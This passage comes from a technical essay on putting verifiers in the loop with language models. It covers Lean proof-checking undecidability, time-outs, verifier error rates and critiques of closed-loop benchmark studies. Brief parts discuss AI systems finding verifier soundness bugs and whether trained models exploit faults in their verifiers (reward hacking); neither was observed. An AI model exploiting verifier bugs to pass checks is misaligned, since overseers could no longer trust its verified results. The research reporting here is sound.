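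Carneiro outlined why definitional equality in Lean is undecidable in his replies to Vergo. One can build a pair of expressions from a Turing machine, an idealized computer, so that the two are definitionally equal exactly when the machine halts. A procedure that decided every such equality would therefore solve the halting problem. Carneiro admits that his paper on the subject "kind of handwaves" the encoding of the machine. Proving that the two expressions are not equal when the machine runs forever also requires a proof that Lean's rules don't make too many things equal, which he calls "a very hard theorem". Specialists cite the result as established, but as of that exchange in July 2025, nobody had formalized the argument in Lean.

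Informal arguments in this area warrant some caution. In *unique typing*, Carneiro (2018) announced a proof that every expression in Lean has essentially one type. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro treats this property as a conjecture again, because the published proof relied on a faulty lemma, but adds that Lean's soundness doesn't depend on the property.

*Lean4Lean* also gives a concrete case of non-termination, based on a construction by Coquand and Abel. A checker that follows the reduction rules runs forever when checking whether a certain expression, defined in a few lines of code, equals 1. This shows that the kernel needs a limit, but it doesn't prove undecidability. A better procedure might settle the same question, just as a better procedure than the left-recursive Prolog rule can settle reachability in a finite graph.

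Proof checking can still be decidable in other systems. Carneiro calls the reasons for Lean's undecidability the "wrong" ones and points out that Rocq, a very similar system, has decidable checking. Even in Lean, definitional equality is semi-decidable, and in 2018 Carneiro mentioned a procedure for confirming it. A fuller certificate that recorded every conversion step would remove the difficulty, because the checker would not have to search for them. A small addition often helps too. Blanqui and Vaishnav note that the equality test in Lean's actual kernel is not transitive, so it may confirm A = B and B = C but fail on A = C. The proof writer can then add B as an intermediate step.

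### What a time-out costs

Carneiro set Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean itself, to stop with an error when nested recursive calls reach a depth of 1,000. That limit was high enough to check all of Mathlib. When Sutherland ran Lean4Lean on the Riemann proof, 175,182 of the 175,187 files passed on the default settings. The other five hit the limit during long computations and passed once Sutherland raised it.

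A loop that treated those time-outs as final rejections would have rejected a correct proof, but it would not have accepted a wrong one. Suppose a verifier is sound and accepts only when it finishes its check. If it must stop after *T* steps, it accepts only artifacts that it would also accept with unlimited time. The limited verifier is therefore still sound, and raising *T* can only add correct artifacts to those it accepts.

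The limited verifier also always halts. It decides whether the full check succeeds within *T* steps, which is decidable even when correctness isn't. A closed loop therefore needs only a sound procedure that confirms enough correct artifacts within a limit its users can accept, not one that decides correctness in every case.

The controller must keep "no verdict" separate from "pass". In Sutherland's tests, two older checkers declined the Riemann proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, and the log records this separately from a rejection. The check's limit should count steps, not seconds, because otherwise the same artifact can pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one, which violates Gasparro and Ciancarini's requirement of determinism.

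Time-outs can make the check unsound if the verifier looks for faults instead of a proof. If a search for a counterexample runs out of time and the controller treats that as approval, it can accept a wrong artifact. A test suite works this way by design. A program that fails on a share *s* of inputs passes *m* randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − *s*)*ᵐ*. If it fails on 1 percent of inputs, it passes 100 tests 37 percent of the time and 300 tests 5 percent of the time.

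Soundness can also fail because of a bug in the verifier. Carneiro's work on verifying Lean4Lean uncovered one in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a short spike of such discoveries in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs. He had not seen an AI agent exploit one in Lean unless someone told it to. In response, he wrote con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. The proof needs an outside assumption because, by Gödel's theorem, Lean can't prove its own soundness without one.

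### Verifiers compared

Gasparro and Ciancarini propose several verifiers besides the Python interpreter and treat them as having the same three properties. An OWL reasoner, for instance, checks whether statements in a formal vocabulary contradict one another. An answer set programming (ASP) solver such as Clingo takes logical rules and looks for sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy them in a particular way. These tools differ widely in whether they halt and how much computation they need.

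Two other common tools are SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and SMT solvers, which do the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic or other mathematical theories. The table gives worst-case complexity, and solvers often do much better in practice. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

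| Verifier | What it checks | Does it always halt? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring checker | Is this coloring proper? | Yes | At most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons |
| Plan validator | Does this plan reach the goal? | Yes | Proportional to the plan's length |
| Planner | Does any plan reach the goal? | Yes with finitely many states; with unbounded numbers, not in general | PSPACE-complete in the standard finite case |
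| SAT checker | Do these values make the formula true? | Yes | Proportional to the formula's length |
| SAT solver | Do any values make it true? | Yes | NP-complete |
| SMT solver | The same, with added theories | Depends on the theory; can return "unknown" | NP-complete for linear integer arithmetic without quantifiers; no general procedure once unknown integers are multiplied |
| ASP checker | Is this an answer set of a program without variables? | Yes | Polynomial for basic rules; harder if rules offer alternatives |
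| ASP solver | Is there any answer set? | Yes without variables; removing them may never finish if rules build ever larger terms | NP-complete for basic rules without variables; removing variables can enlarge the program exponentially |
| OWL reasoner | Are these statements consistent? | Yes for OWL 2 DL; no for OWL 2 Full | At least doubly exponential for DL; polynomial for the restricted EL profile |
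| Python interpreter | Does this script finish with the expected output? | No | As long as the script runs, up to the limit |
| Lean's kernel | Does this proof establish this statement? | Not under the full rules; limits stop it | Minutes for the Riemann proof with the fastest checkers |

As with colorings, checking a solution is easier than finding one throughout the table, and in some rows the search is not guaranteed to halt.

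An SMT solver's "unknown" should be treated like a time-out. To verify a program, a user typically has the solver look for an input that makes the program fail. "Satisfiable" means that such an input exists, and the solver can usually supply it as a certificate. "Unsatisfiable" means that the program is correct in the respect tested. "Unknown" establishes neither, so the program has not passed. Better solvers will not remove every "unknown", because no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution.

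A check that halts in theory may still need more computing resources than are available. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how its author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled.

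### The arithmetic of verifier error

The earlier formula for the share of accepted artifacts that are correct assumed a verifier that passes every correct one. Many verifiers reject some correct artifacts or time out on them. Let *n*, the *false rejection rate*, be the share of correct artifacts lost in this way. With *p* still the chance that an attempt is correct and *f* the false acceptance rate, an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability *p*(1 − *n*) instead of *p*, and the share becomes

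*p*(1 − *n*) / (*p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a model is right once in 20 attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct artifact and 2 percent of wrong ones, then *p* = 0.05, *n* = 0 and *f* = 0.02. The share of accepted artifacts that are correct is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019), or about 72 percent. More than a quarter of the accepted artifacts are wrong, although the verifier rejects 98 percent of wrong artifacts.

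Independent retries don't raise this share. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is accepted, right or wrong. The loop ends on attempt *k* with a correct artifact with probability (1 − *a*)*ᵏ*⁻¹*p*(1 − *n*), and with a wrong one with probability (1 − *a*)*ᵏ*⁻¹(1 − *p*)*f*. The first factor is the same in both, so the ratio of correct to wrong is the same on every attempt. Retrying produces more answers, but they are no more trustworthy:

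| Attempts allowed | Correct artifact accepted | Wrong artifact accepted | Nothing accepted | Correct share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 93% | 72% |
| 15 | 48% | 18% | 34% | 72% |
| 50 | 70% | 27% | 3% | 72% |

When problems differ in difficulty, retries lower the share of accepted artifacts that are correct. Suppose the model is right half the time on half of the problems and never right on the rest, with *f* = 0.02 and *n* = 0 as before. After one attempt per problem, 94 percent of accepted artifacts are correct. The loop soon finishes the solvable problems and keeps retrying the others, where anything it accepts is wrong. With up to 50 attempts per problem, the share falls to 60 percent, and with no limit it approaches 49 percent.

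The formula also shows how time-outs affect the share of accepted artifacts that are correct. If *f* = 0, any artifact the verifier accepts is correct, whatever *n* is. If *f* is above zero and time-outs affect correct and wrong artifacts equally, both terms shrink by the same factor and the share doesn't change. The share drops only if correct artifacts time out more often than the wrong ones that would otherwise have passed. In the example above, losing half of the correct artifacts and none of the wrong ones lowers the share from 72 to 57 percent.

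Adding a second verifier with unrelated faults helps a lot, while rerunning a deterministic verifier on the same artifact doesn't. If each verifier independently passes 2 percent of wrong artifacts, both pass only 0.04 percent, and the share of accepted artifacts that are correct rises to 99 percent. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Carneiro modeled Lean4Lean closely on Lean's original kernel, so most of the bugs and peculiarities he found in one are also in the other. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and a checker with a different design.

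### A verifier with a measured error rate

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, provide figures for a verifier of this imperfect kind. They dropped one hypothesis from each of a set of undergraduate mathematics theorems, which gave 4,707 conjectures that they classed as false. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", because 2 is a counterexample. The language model had to write a counterexample to each conjecture, and a Python program made for that conjecture checked whether it met the remaining hypotheses and violated the conclusion.

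A counterexample is a certificate, so these checks are usually quick. When Zouak and colleagues ran the verifiers on the reference counterexamples in their test set, the median check took 132 milliseconds and the slowest took 326, below the eight-second limit. But a language model had written the verifiers, and some of them replaced a general condition with a finite or heuristic test. Zouak and colleagues therefore audited the verdicts by hand. Of 101 accepted outputs, 99 were valid counterexamples, and of 76 rejected outputs, 74 were invalid.

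The reported "false-accept rate" of 2.0 percent is the share of accepted outputs that were wrong, whereas *f* in the formula is the share of wrong outputs that were accepted. In the audit, the verifiers accepted two of the 76 wrong outputs, so *f* is about 2.6 percent if the sample reflects the usual mix. The corresponding *n* is 2 in 101, or 2.0 percent.

A verifier with these rates is good enough for a model that is right half the time, because 97 percent of the outputs it accepts would be correct. For a model that is right once in 20 attempts, about 66 percent would be correct. The 66 percent figure is uncertain because *f* was estimated from only two errors in 76 cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for *f* runs from about 0.3 to 9 percent, so the share of this model's accepted outputs that are correct could be anywhere from 94 down to 36 percent.

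The experiment also suggests that some conjectures were far harder than others. The untrained model, Qwen3-4B, passed the check on 30 percent of conjectures in one attempt. If every conjecture had had that chance of success, eight independent attempts would have solved 94 percent of them, but eight sampled attempts solved 49 percent. The comparison is rough because the single attempt always chose the most likely word, while the eight attempts used random sampling, but the gap is large. If difficulty did vary this much, later successes should include a larger share of false ones. The audit can't confirm this, because its figures pool outputs from different models and training runs.

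Retries are most dangerous when a conjecture is true. No counterexample exists, so *p* = 0 and every acceptance is an error. Zouak and colleagues found that fine-tuning only on counterexamples reduced the share of 347 true theorems that the model recognized as true from 27 percent to zero, and the model invented counterexamples instead. Further training with the verifier's verdict as the reward raised that share to about two thirds, and the audit found no sign that the model had learned to exploit faults in the verifiers.

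### When competent judges disagree

This arithmetic assumes that each artifact is either correct or not. Suppose instead that 60 percent of competent judges find a timetable convenient and 40 percent don't. A deterministic verifier always gives that timetable the same verdict, which will match a randomly chosen judge's at most 60 percent of the time, however much computation the verifier uses.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a general limit of this kind from information theory. Let *X* be the prompt and *Y* the reference output. The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures the uncertainty about *Y* in bits, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known. Majumdar defines the *reliability ceiling* as

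*R*\* = (*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)) / *H*(*Y*),

the fraction of the uncertainty that the prompt removes. A model that sees only the prompt can't produce an output that carries more information about *Y* than the prompt does, because processing can lose information but not create it. This holds for a model of any size.

The ceiling *R*\* differs from the verifier's success rate. Suppose all judges agree on half of the timetables, calling equal numbers convenient and inconvenient, and split evenly on each of the others. Before we see the timetable, a randomly chosen judge's verdict has one bit of uncertainty. Seeing the timetable removes half a bit on average, so *R*\* = 0.5. But a verifier that gives the agreed verdict where there is one and guesses otherwise matches the judge 75 percent of the time.

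Majumdar looked for evidence that ceilings differ between tasks by checking whether the leading models' scores on public benchmarks had bunched together. The best scores were nearly perfect on mathematics benchmarks where this had happened, but on most writing benchmarks scores had bunched together well below the maximum. Irreducible disagreement would produce that lower plateau, but so could similar training data or a grader that rarely gives full marks.

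Majumdar calls a task "fully verifiable" when the prompt determines the output, so that *R*\* = 1. The halting problem meets this definition, because a program and its input determine whether the program halts, but no verifier can decide every case. The ceiling *R*\* measures whether the prompt determines the answer, not whether anyone can compute it. It therefore can't explain why a calculator or a verifier helps on a fully specified problem. The tool's output follows from the prompt and the model's attempt, so the tool adds no information about the answer in this sense and helps only by doing work that the model failed to do.

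The choice of reference output also matters. The five-vertex graph has six proper colorings. If *Y* is drawn from them at random, a model that always returns a proper coloring matches it only one time in six, even though every answer is correct. Majumdar recognizes the problem and proposes treating all outputs that pass the same tests as equivalent. But Majumdar's result that benchmark rankings must vary between runs when *R*\* is below 1 assumes exact matching against a randomly drawn reference. This variation would disappear for the coloring task if a verifier scored the answers.

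Majumdar also gives a lower limit on how often a model must fail. For an output of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V*, where at most *N* possible references count as close enough to any one output, the failure rate is at least

(*H*(*Y*) − log 2*N*) / (*L* log *V*) − *R*\*.

This limit is often uninformative. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token could carry 16 bits. If the text actually carries 4 bits per token, the first term is at most 0.25, so the limit is zero or negative whenever the prompt removes at least a quarter of the uncertainty. The same reasoning supports a stronger version, which replaces *H*(*Y*) with (1 − *R*\*)*H*(*Y*) and subtracts nothing at the end. With *R*\* = 0.5 and a negligible *N*, this version gives a failure rate of at least 12.5 percent, while the published formula gives no useful limit.

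The claim about permanent disagreement depends on how Majumdar divides the missing information. One part is *resolvable*, such as preferences the user could state. The other is *subjective* and has no determinate value, so no added context can close that part of the gap. But the theorem behind this conclusion builds the permanent gap into its assumptions, because it assumes that added context reveals nothing about the subjective part beyond what the prompt and the resolvable part already reveal.

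Whether a gap is resolvable can depend on whose verdict counts. If the judges disagree about the timetable because they live at different distances from the campus, naming one judge and stating that judge's commute resolves the gap. The gap stays open if that same judge approves the timetable on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday for no identifiable reason.

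## Does closing the loop cause the improvement?

Gasparro and Ciancarini found that models did far better once a program ran the code they wrote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, went from 56 to 100 percent on mazes and from 13 to 97 percent on scheduling problems. Gasparro and Ciancarini attribute both gains entirely to the closed loop. But the program also does computation that the model would otherwise have to do itself, and that alone could raise the scores.

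### Mazes with keys and doors

In the maze task, the solver walks through a grid from a start square to a goal. Uppercase letters mark locked doors, and each door opens only after the solver steps on its key, the matching lowercase letter. Heading straight for the goal can fail because a key may lie in the other direction.

Planning a route requires tracking which keys have been collected as well as the position, because the moves available from a square can depend on the keys held. A grid with *n* squares per side and *k* keys therefore has up to *n*² × 2ᵏ states, which is at most 128 for the easy mazes, 400 for the medium ones and 1,152 for the hard ones.

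Each model worked under three conditions. In *prose*, it reasoned in words and listed the coordinates of a path. In *traced code*, it wrote a breadth-first search, a program that examines every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The model then had to work out which path the program would return, without running it. In *executed code*, a Python interpreter ran the program and the model saw the output.

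| Model and condition | Easy (8 × 8, 1 key) | Medium (10 × 10, 2 keys) | Hard (12 × 12, 3 keys) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 87% | 93% | 33% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, traced code | 100% | 40% | 27% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, executed code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 100% | 71% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, traced code | 100% | 43% | 33% | 60% |
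| Gemini 2.5 Flash, executed code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude had 15 trials at each level, or 45 per condition. It got all 45 right with executed code and 25 with traced code, a difference far too large to be chance. It got 32 right with prose, but the difference between prose and traced code could easily be chance (*p* = 0.19), so the experiment doesn't establish that writing code without running it makes the model worse. When tracing, Claude often wrote a correct search and then gave a path that the search would never return, such as one that went through a door without its key.

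The Gemini figures can't come from the 15 trials per level that Gasparro and Ciancarini report. Ten correct out of 15 is 67 percent and eleven is 73 percent, so 71 percent is impossible, as are 43 and 50 percent. Seven easy, seven medium and six hard trials would reproduce every Gemini figure in the table, including the overall scores, and so would multiples of those numbers. The replication may therefore rest on 20 trials per condition instead of 45. Its main result would still be unlikely to be chance, with 12 correct out of 20 against 20 out of 20 (*p* ≈ 0.003).

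### Scheduling with Clingo

The scheduling experiment used the same design with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Clingo. Some jobs had to finish before others could start, and no machine could do two jobs at once. The deadline was the shortest possible time for finishing all the jobs. Five problems had 10 jobs on 3 machines, and 25 had 14 jobs on 4 machines.

Working in prose, the model found a correct schedule in 7 of 30 trials (23 percent). When it wrote Clingo rules and worked out the solver's answer itself, it succeeded in 4 (13 percent). When Clingo ran the rules and the model could revise them, with up to three attempts in all, it succeeded in 29 (97 percent). The other two conditions allowed only one attempt.

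The errors differed between conditions. In 13 of the 23 prose failures, the model left jobs out of the schedule. In 14 of the 26 failures with untested rules, the schedule put two jobs on the same machine at once because the rules against overlap were incomplete.

With Clingo running, 47 percent of first attempts were correct, compared with about 80 percent of first attempts at the Python maze programs. Gasparro and Ciancarini write that all 19 first-attempt failures came from incomplete rules about overlap, not from faulty syntax. But 47 percent of 30 trials is 14 successes, which leaves 16 failures, and 19 failures would mean a first-attempt success rate of 37 percent. Perhaps 19 is the number of failed submissions over all rounds. The one trial that never succeeded failed twice more after its first attempt, which brings the 16 failures to 18, and one more failure in another trial would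 make 19.

### Two reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long intermediate work before they answer, and Gasparro and Ciancarini tested whether this could replace the external loop. They first gave the original mazes to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both models did so well under all three conditions that the results didn't distinguish the conditions. Gasparro and Ciancarini then made the mazes harder until differences appeared, and settled on 12 × 12 grids with four keys, which have up to 2,304 states. Each model had ten trials per condition.

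Gemini 3 Flash solved every maze under every condition, so the comparison used path length. On average, its paths were 1.30 times the shortest possible length in prose, 1.04 times with traced code and 1.00 times with executed code. A longer path is still a correct way to reach the goal, but with traced code it also shows that the model didn't follow its own program, because a breadth-first search always returns a shortest path. In one trial, the model's path passed over key *c* at step 14, and its account later described a five-step trip back to the same square to collect the key. The path took 52 steps, while running the model's code would have given a path of 42.

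Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all ten mazes with executed code, eight in prose, and none with traced code. In every failure, it reached its limit of 32,000 output tokens before giving a path. Gasparro and Ciancarini let one traced-code trial run past the limit, and the model produced about 127,000 tokens in 27 minutes without writing the search program. It repeatedly wrote that it would, then calculated distances between keys by hand and compared orders for collecting them.

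These trials show that the two models can fail in this way, but not how often they would on ordinary mazes, because Gasparro and Ciancarini chose the difficulty to bring out a difference. The newer models' scores were saturated on the original mazes, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27 percent with traced code. This counts against Gasparro and Ciancarini's conclusion that a closed external loop "cannot be approximated internally regardless of inference budget".

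### Computation, attempts and feedback

Gasparro and Ciancarini reason that the model writes the same kind of program whether or not anyone runs it, so the gain from running it must come from the closed loop. But cutting off execution removes more than the loop. When the code is executed, Python searches the maze and Clingo searches for the schedule, whereas a model that traces the code has to do that searching itself. A model that wrote a correct program on its first attempt would score 100 percent with executed code even without a loop.

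The first-attempt rates show roughly how much of each gain came from running the code and how much from the loop. In scheduling, Claude went from 13 to 47 percent when Clingo ran the rules, before Claude received any feedback. Only the further rise from 47 to 97 percent can come from the loop, as the anonymous reviewer for Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence pointed out. On the mazes, running the code once would account for the rise from 56 to about 80 percent, and the loop for the last 20 points.

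Even the rise from 47 to 97 percent combines the effects of feedback and extra attempts. Repeated attempts can work well without a diagnosis, although Gasparro and Ciancarini dismiss them as "uninformed repetition". If each attempt had an independent 14-in-30 chance, three attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (16/30)³, or 85 percent. Feedback would then account for only 12 of the 50 points. Its true share is probably larger, because a model that gets the overlap rule wrong is likely to repeat the mistake. The experiment can't show how large that share is, because it doesn't compare one execution with several, or a diagnosis with a bare pass or fail.

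The source of the feedback is also unclear. Gasparro and Ciancarini say that Python reported wall crossings and missing keys, and that Clingo identified the violated constraint. But Python raises no error when a search passes through walls, and Clingo returns an overlapping schedule if the rules permit one. Those reports must have come from a separate checker that encoded the actual requirements. The prose and traced-code conditions did not receive feedback from that checker.

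In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) ran the missing single-execution condition, also with Clingo. They tested five models on logic-grid puzzles, unusual Sudokus, the renamed Blocks World and problems about rules with exceptions. The models answered directly, wrote a Clingo program that ran once, or revised the program after seeing Clingo's output.

| Model | No solver | One run | With revisions |
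|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 83.7% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.3% | 65.1% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.4% | 36.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52.3% | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.3% | 31.5% | 45.0% |
| Average | 51.3% | 54.6% | 78.0% |

On average, a single solver run added 3 points and revisions added another 23, so iteration mattered much more than delegating the search. The results varied widely between models, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro got two thirds of its gain from the single run. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 27 points on a single run and benefited from the solver only with revisions.

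The revisions mostly repaired syntax. On the grid puzzles and Sudokus, the four reasoning models' final programs contained 360 syntax errors without revisions and 18 with them. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127, partly because a syntax error can hide a deeper mistake. In Gasparro and Ciancarini's experiment, by contrast, the faults were in the meaning of the rules, and the loop repaired nearly all of them. Their separate checker may explain the difference. Ishay and Lee's models received only Clingo's output and decided when to stop. Between 5 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 37 percent (DeepSeek V3) of the answers they approved were wrong.

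Ishay and Lee classify Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reasoning model, but Gasparro and Ciancarini call it non-thinking. Unless they switched its reasoning off, their maze replication doesn't test a non-thinking model.

Writing code in an unfamiliar language shows the effect of iteration without delegated search, because the model writes the whole answer and the compiler only checks it. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026), models wrote programs in ABAP, SAP's business programming language, and received the compiler's messages for up to five further rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest first-round score, 24.1 percent. GPT-5 started no higher than that and reached 77.1 percent by the end, a gain of at least 53 points.

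Blind retrying could account for that, since six independent attempts with a 24.1 percent chance each would produce at least one success 81 percent of the time. But it is a poor explanation for Llama 3.3 70B, which got nothing right in the first round and reached 20.8 percent after feedback.

A symbolic tool can also improve results through its own computation while the checking stays the same. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes loop invariants for C programs and a verifier, ESBMC, checks every proposal. In the full version, a symbolic procedure first generates simple invariants by comparing variables and constants, then gives the model those that ESBMC can prove. That procedure solved 75 of 499 problems without calling a model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, the full version solved 342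 problems and a version without the symbolic phase solved 307. The supplied invariants do not account for all 35 extra problems, because the full version also splits the model's proposals into parts and recombines the ones that work.

On other tasks, running code adds almost nothing. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub issues, and varied only the agents' access to execution. Two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, fixed 1.25 percentage points more bugs with unlimited execution than when they were told not to run tests and the projects' dependencies weren't installed. That is about five bugs in 400 attempts, and the difference isn't statistically significant. An open-source agent with a smaller model fixed 10 percent of the bugs either way.

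The commercial agents usually found the right file by reading, and more than half of their repairs took a single edit. They had a loop, but its verifier was the tests they chose to run, and between 81 and 100 percent of their failed repairs had passed those tests before failing the official ones. A mechanical search through a thousand states is different, because reading the code doesn't reveal the result.

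### The case for bounded computation

Gasparro and Ciancarini attribute the maze failures to a problem of *provenance*, meaning that the model supposedly can't tell facts from plausible guesses. For example, it may treat a key as collected when it hasn't been. The journal's reviewer proposed a simpler explanation, that the search needs more computation than the model can do in the space it has.

The reviewer's main evidence is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 100 percent on easy mazes with traced code, even though these mazes also require keeping track of a key. Their scores fell as the number of states grew. A limit on computation would produce this pattern, but an inability to tell computed states from guessed ones should lower scores on small mazes too.

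Very small error rates would be enough to make scores fall as the number of states grows. A model that traces the search state by state, with a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake at each state, would get through 128 states without a mistake 88 percent of the time, 400 states 67 percent of the time and 1,152 states 32 percent of the time. Claude's scores were 100, 40 and 27 percent. The match is loose, as expected, because a search can end before it has visited every state and a model can take shortcuts. Length is also a problem, because a full trace of 2,304 states at 20 tokens each would take about 46,000 tokens, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 was allowed.

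Bounded computation might also make tracing code harder than reasoning in prose. A breadth-first search examines many states that aren't on the final path, while someone reasoning in prose can head for the key and then the door. On the medium mazes, Claude solved 14 of 15 in prose and 6 of 15 by tracing its code.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured this kind of decline on puzzles in which a model must find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of objects into another. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34 percent of those that needed 30, and under 10 percent beyond 50. They model the chance of a mistake at step *d* as ε₀ + *cd*, so that errors become more likely as the reasoning gets longer. The chance of *m* steps without a mistake is then at most

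exp(−ε₀*m* − *cm*(*m* + 1)/2).

With Guo and colleagues' values for GPT-4o, ε₀ = 0.02 and *c* = 0.001, this gives an accuracy of 77 percent at 10 steps, 34 percent at 30 and 10 percent at 50. A constant error of 2 percent per step would give 82, 55 and 36 percent, which declines too slowly to match the measured accuracy. The close fit doesn't independently confirm the formula, because they estimated the values from the same accuracy figures. Twelve models solved 17 to 42 percent of the puzzles when reasoning in text and 76 to 94 percent when reasoning with tools.

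Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the architecture of language models and put the point where accuracy drops below one half at 19 to 31 moves. Results from newer models suggest that this limit depends on how much the model reasons. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes without keys and asked for a shortest path, with no tools. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of 100 with reasoning turned off, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium effort. The models typically turned the picture into a grid of text and searched it step by step in words. On ten 20 × 20 mazes, whose shortest paths ran from 28 to 42 moves, GPT-5.5 solved four at medium effort and ran into its token limit.

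The same model went from failure to near-perfect scores by doing more computation, without any external check, and then failed again when the problem needed more computation than its budget allowed. Bounded computation predicts both changes, whereas the provenance account predicts neither. The provenance account could still explain why a model presents a wrong path without warning. Gasparro and Ciancarini didn't ask their models how sure they were of each step, so their experiments can't test that explanation.

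The most direct evidence on tracing programs comes from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a benchmark of 400 cases in Python and C++. The models saw a program and its input and had to predict the result without running the code. Each program had one input that caused a short run and one that caused a long run. In one case, a loop processed a string of 5 characters in the short run and 1,002 in the long run. The models also had to give the values of certain variables partway through the long run and just after the loop.

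| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables during loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Reasoning again made the largest difference, raising overall scores by 33 to 55 points in the three models tested both with and without it. Longer runs were harder. In 2,397 comparisons on Python programs, changing only the input turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones.

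The number of steps may be only part of the reason, because a longer input also changes the values, the branches taken and the length of the answer. After adjusting for question type and model, run length alone did not clearly predict errors. A model that recognizes the algorithm or finds a formula for the result can skip most of the steps. That might explain why GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted the final output of long runs more often than the variables inside them, although the variable questions also required a stricter answer format.

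Thirty of the cases used a single library routine, the network simplex algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and no other model or setting answered any correctly. The benchmark's correct answers to all 120 questions came from running the code.

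## Could a model check its own work instead?

Gasparro and Ciancarini argue that a language model can't reliably check its own work, so it needs an outside verifier. They start from a theorem that calibrated language models must sometimes invent facts, and conclude that a model has no internal way to distinguish learned facts from guesses.

### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala call a model *calibrated* if, on average, the statements it writes with a given probability have that same probability in the language it learned from. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes models toward calibration because it rewards accurate prediction.

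Suppose half of the lunch reports in the training data appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, implies that about half of future reports won't be in the data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about half of its probability to unseen reports. But it can't distinguish the true unseen reports from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so almost all of that half goes to false reports.

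More precisely, let *M* be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number *n* of training documents. Let *c* measure how far the model is from calibration, with zero meaning perfectly calibrated, and suppose that false statements outnumber true ones by at least *eˢ* to one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the model's statements that are false is at least

*M* − *c* − 3*e*⁻*ˢ*/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*).

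With *M* = 0.5, perfect calibration, a million documents, a million false statements for every true one and δ = 0.01, the last two terms total less than 0.007, so the model invents at least 49 percent of its lunch reports.

The theorem assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, that every fact is true, and that the model writes without a prompt. These simplifications mostly make the model's task easier, which makes the remaining error rate more striking. The crucial assumption is *regularity*, which means that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of appearing. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions with a looser form of this assumption.

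A model can avoid the theorem's limit by giving up calibration. For example, a model that only repeats facts from its training data never invents any. Kalai and Vempala warn that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, and note that later stages of training reduce hallucination but make the model less calibrated.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under the same assumptions about facts, any model that writes statements from outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. The central step in their argument is that if every unseen statement has the same chance *q* of being true, then the expected share of true statements among the unseen ones the model writes is also *q*, however it chooses them. With a million false statements for every true one, *q* is at most about one in a million.

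### Where the theorem doesn't apply

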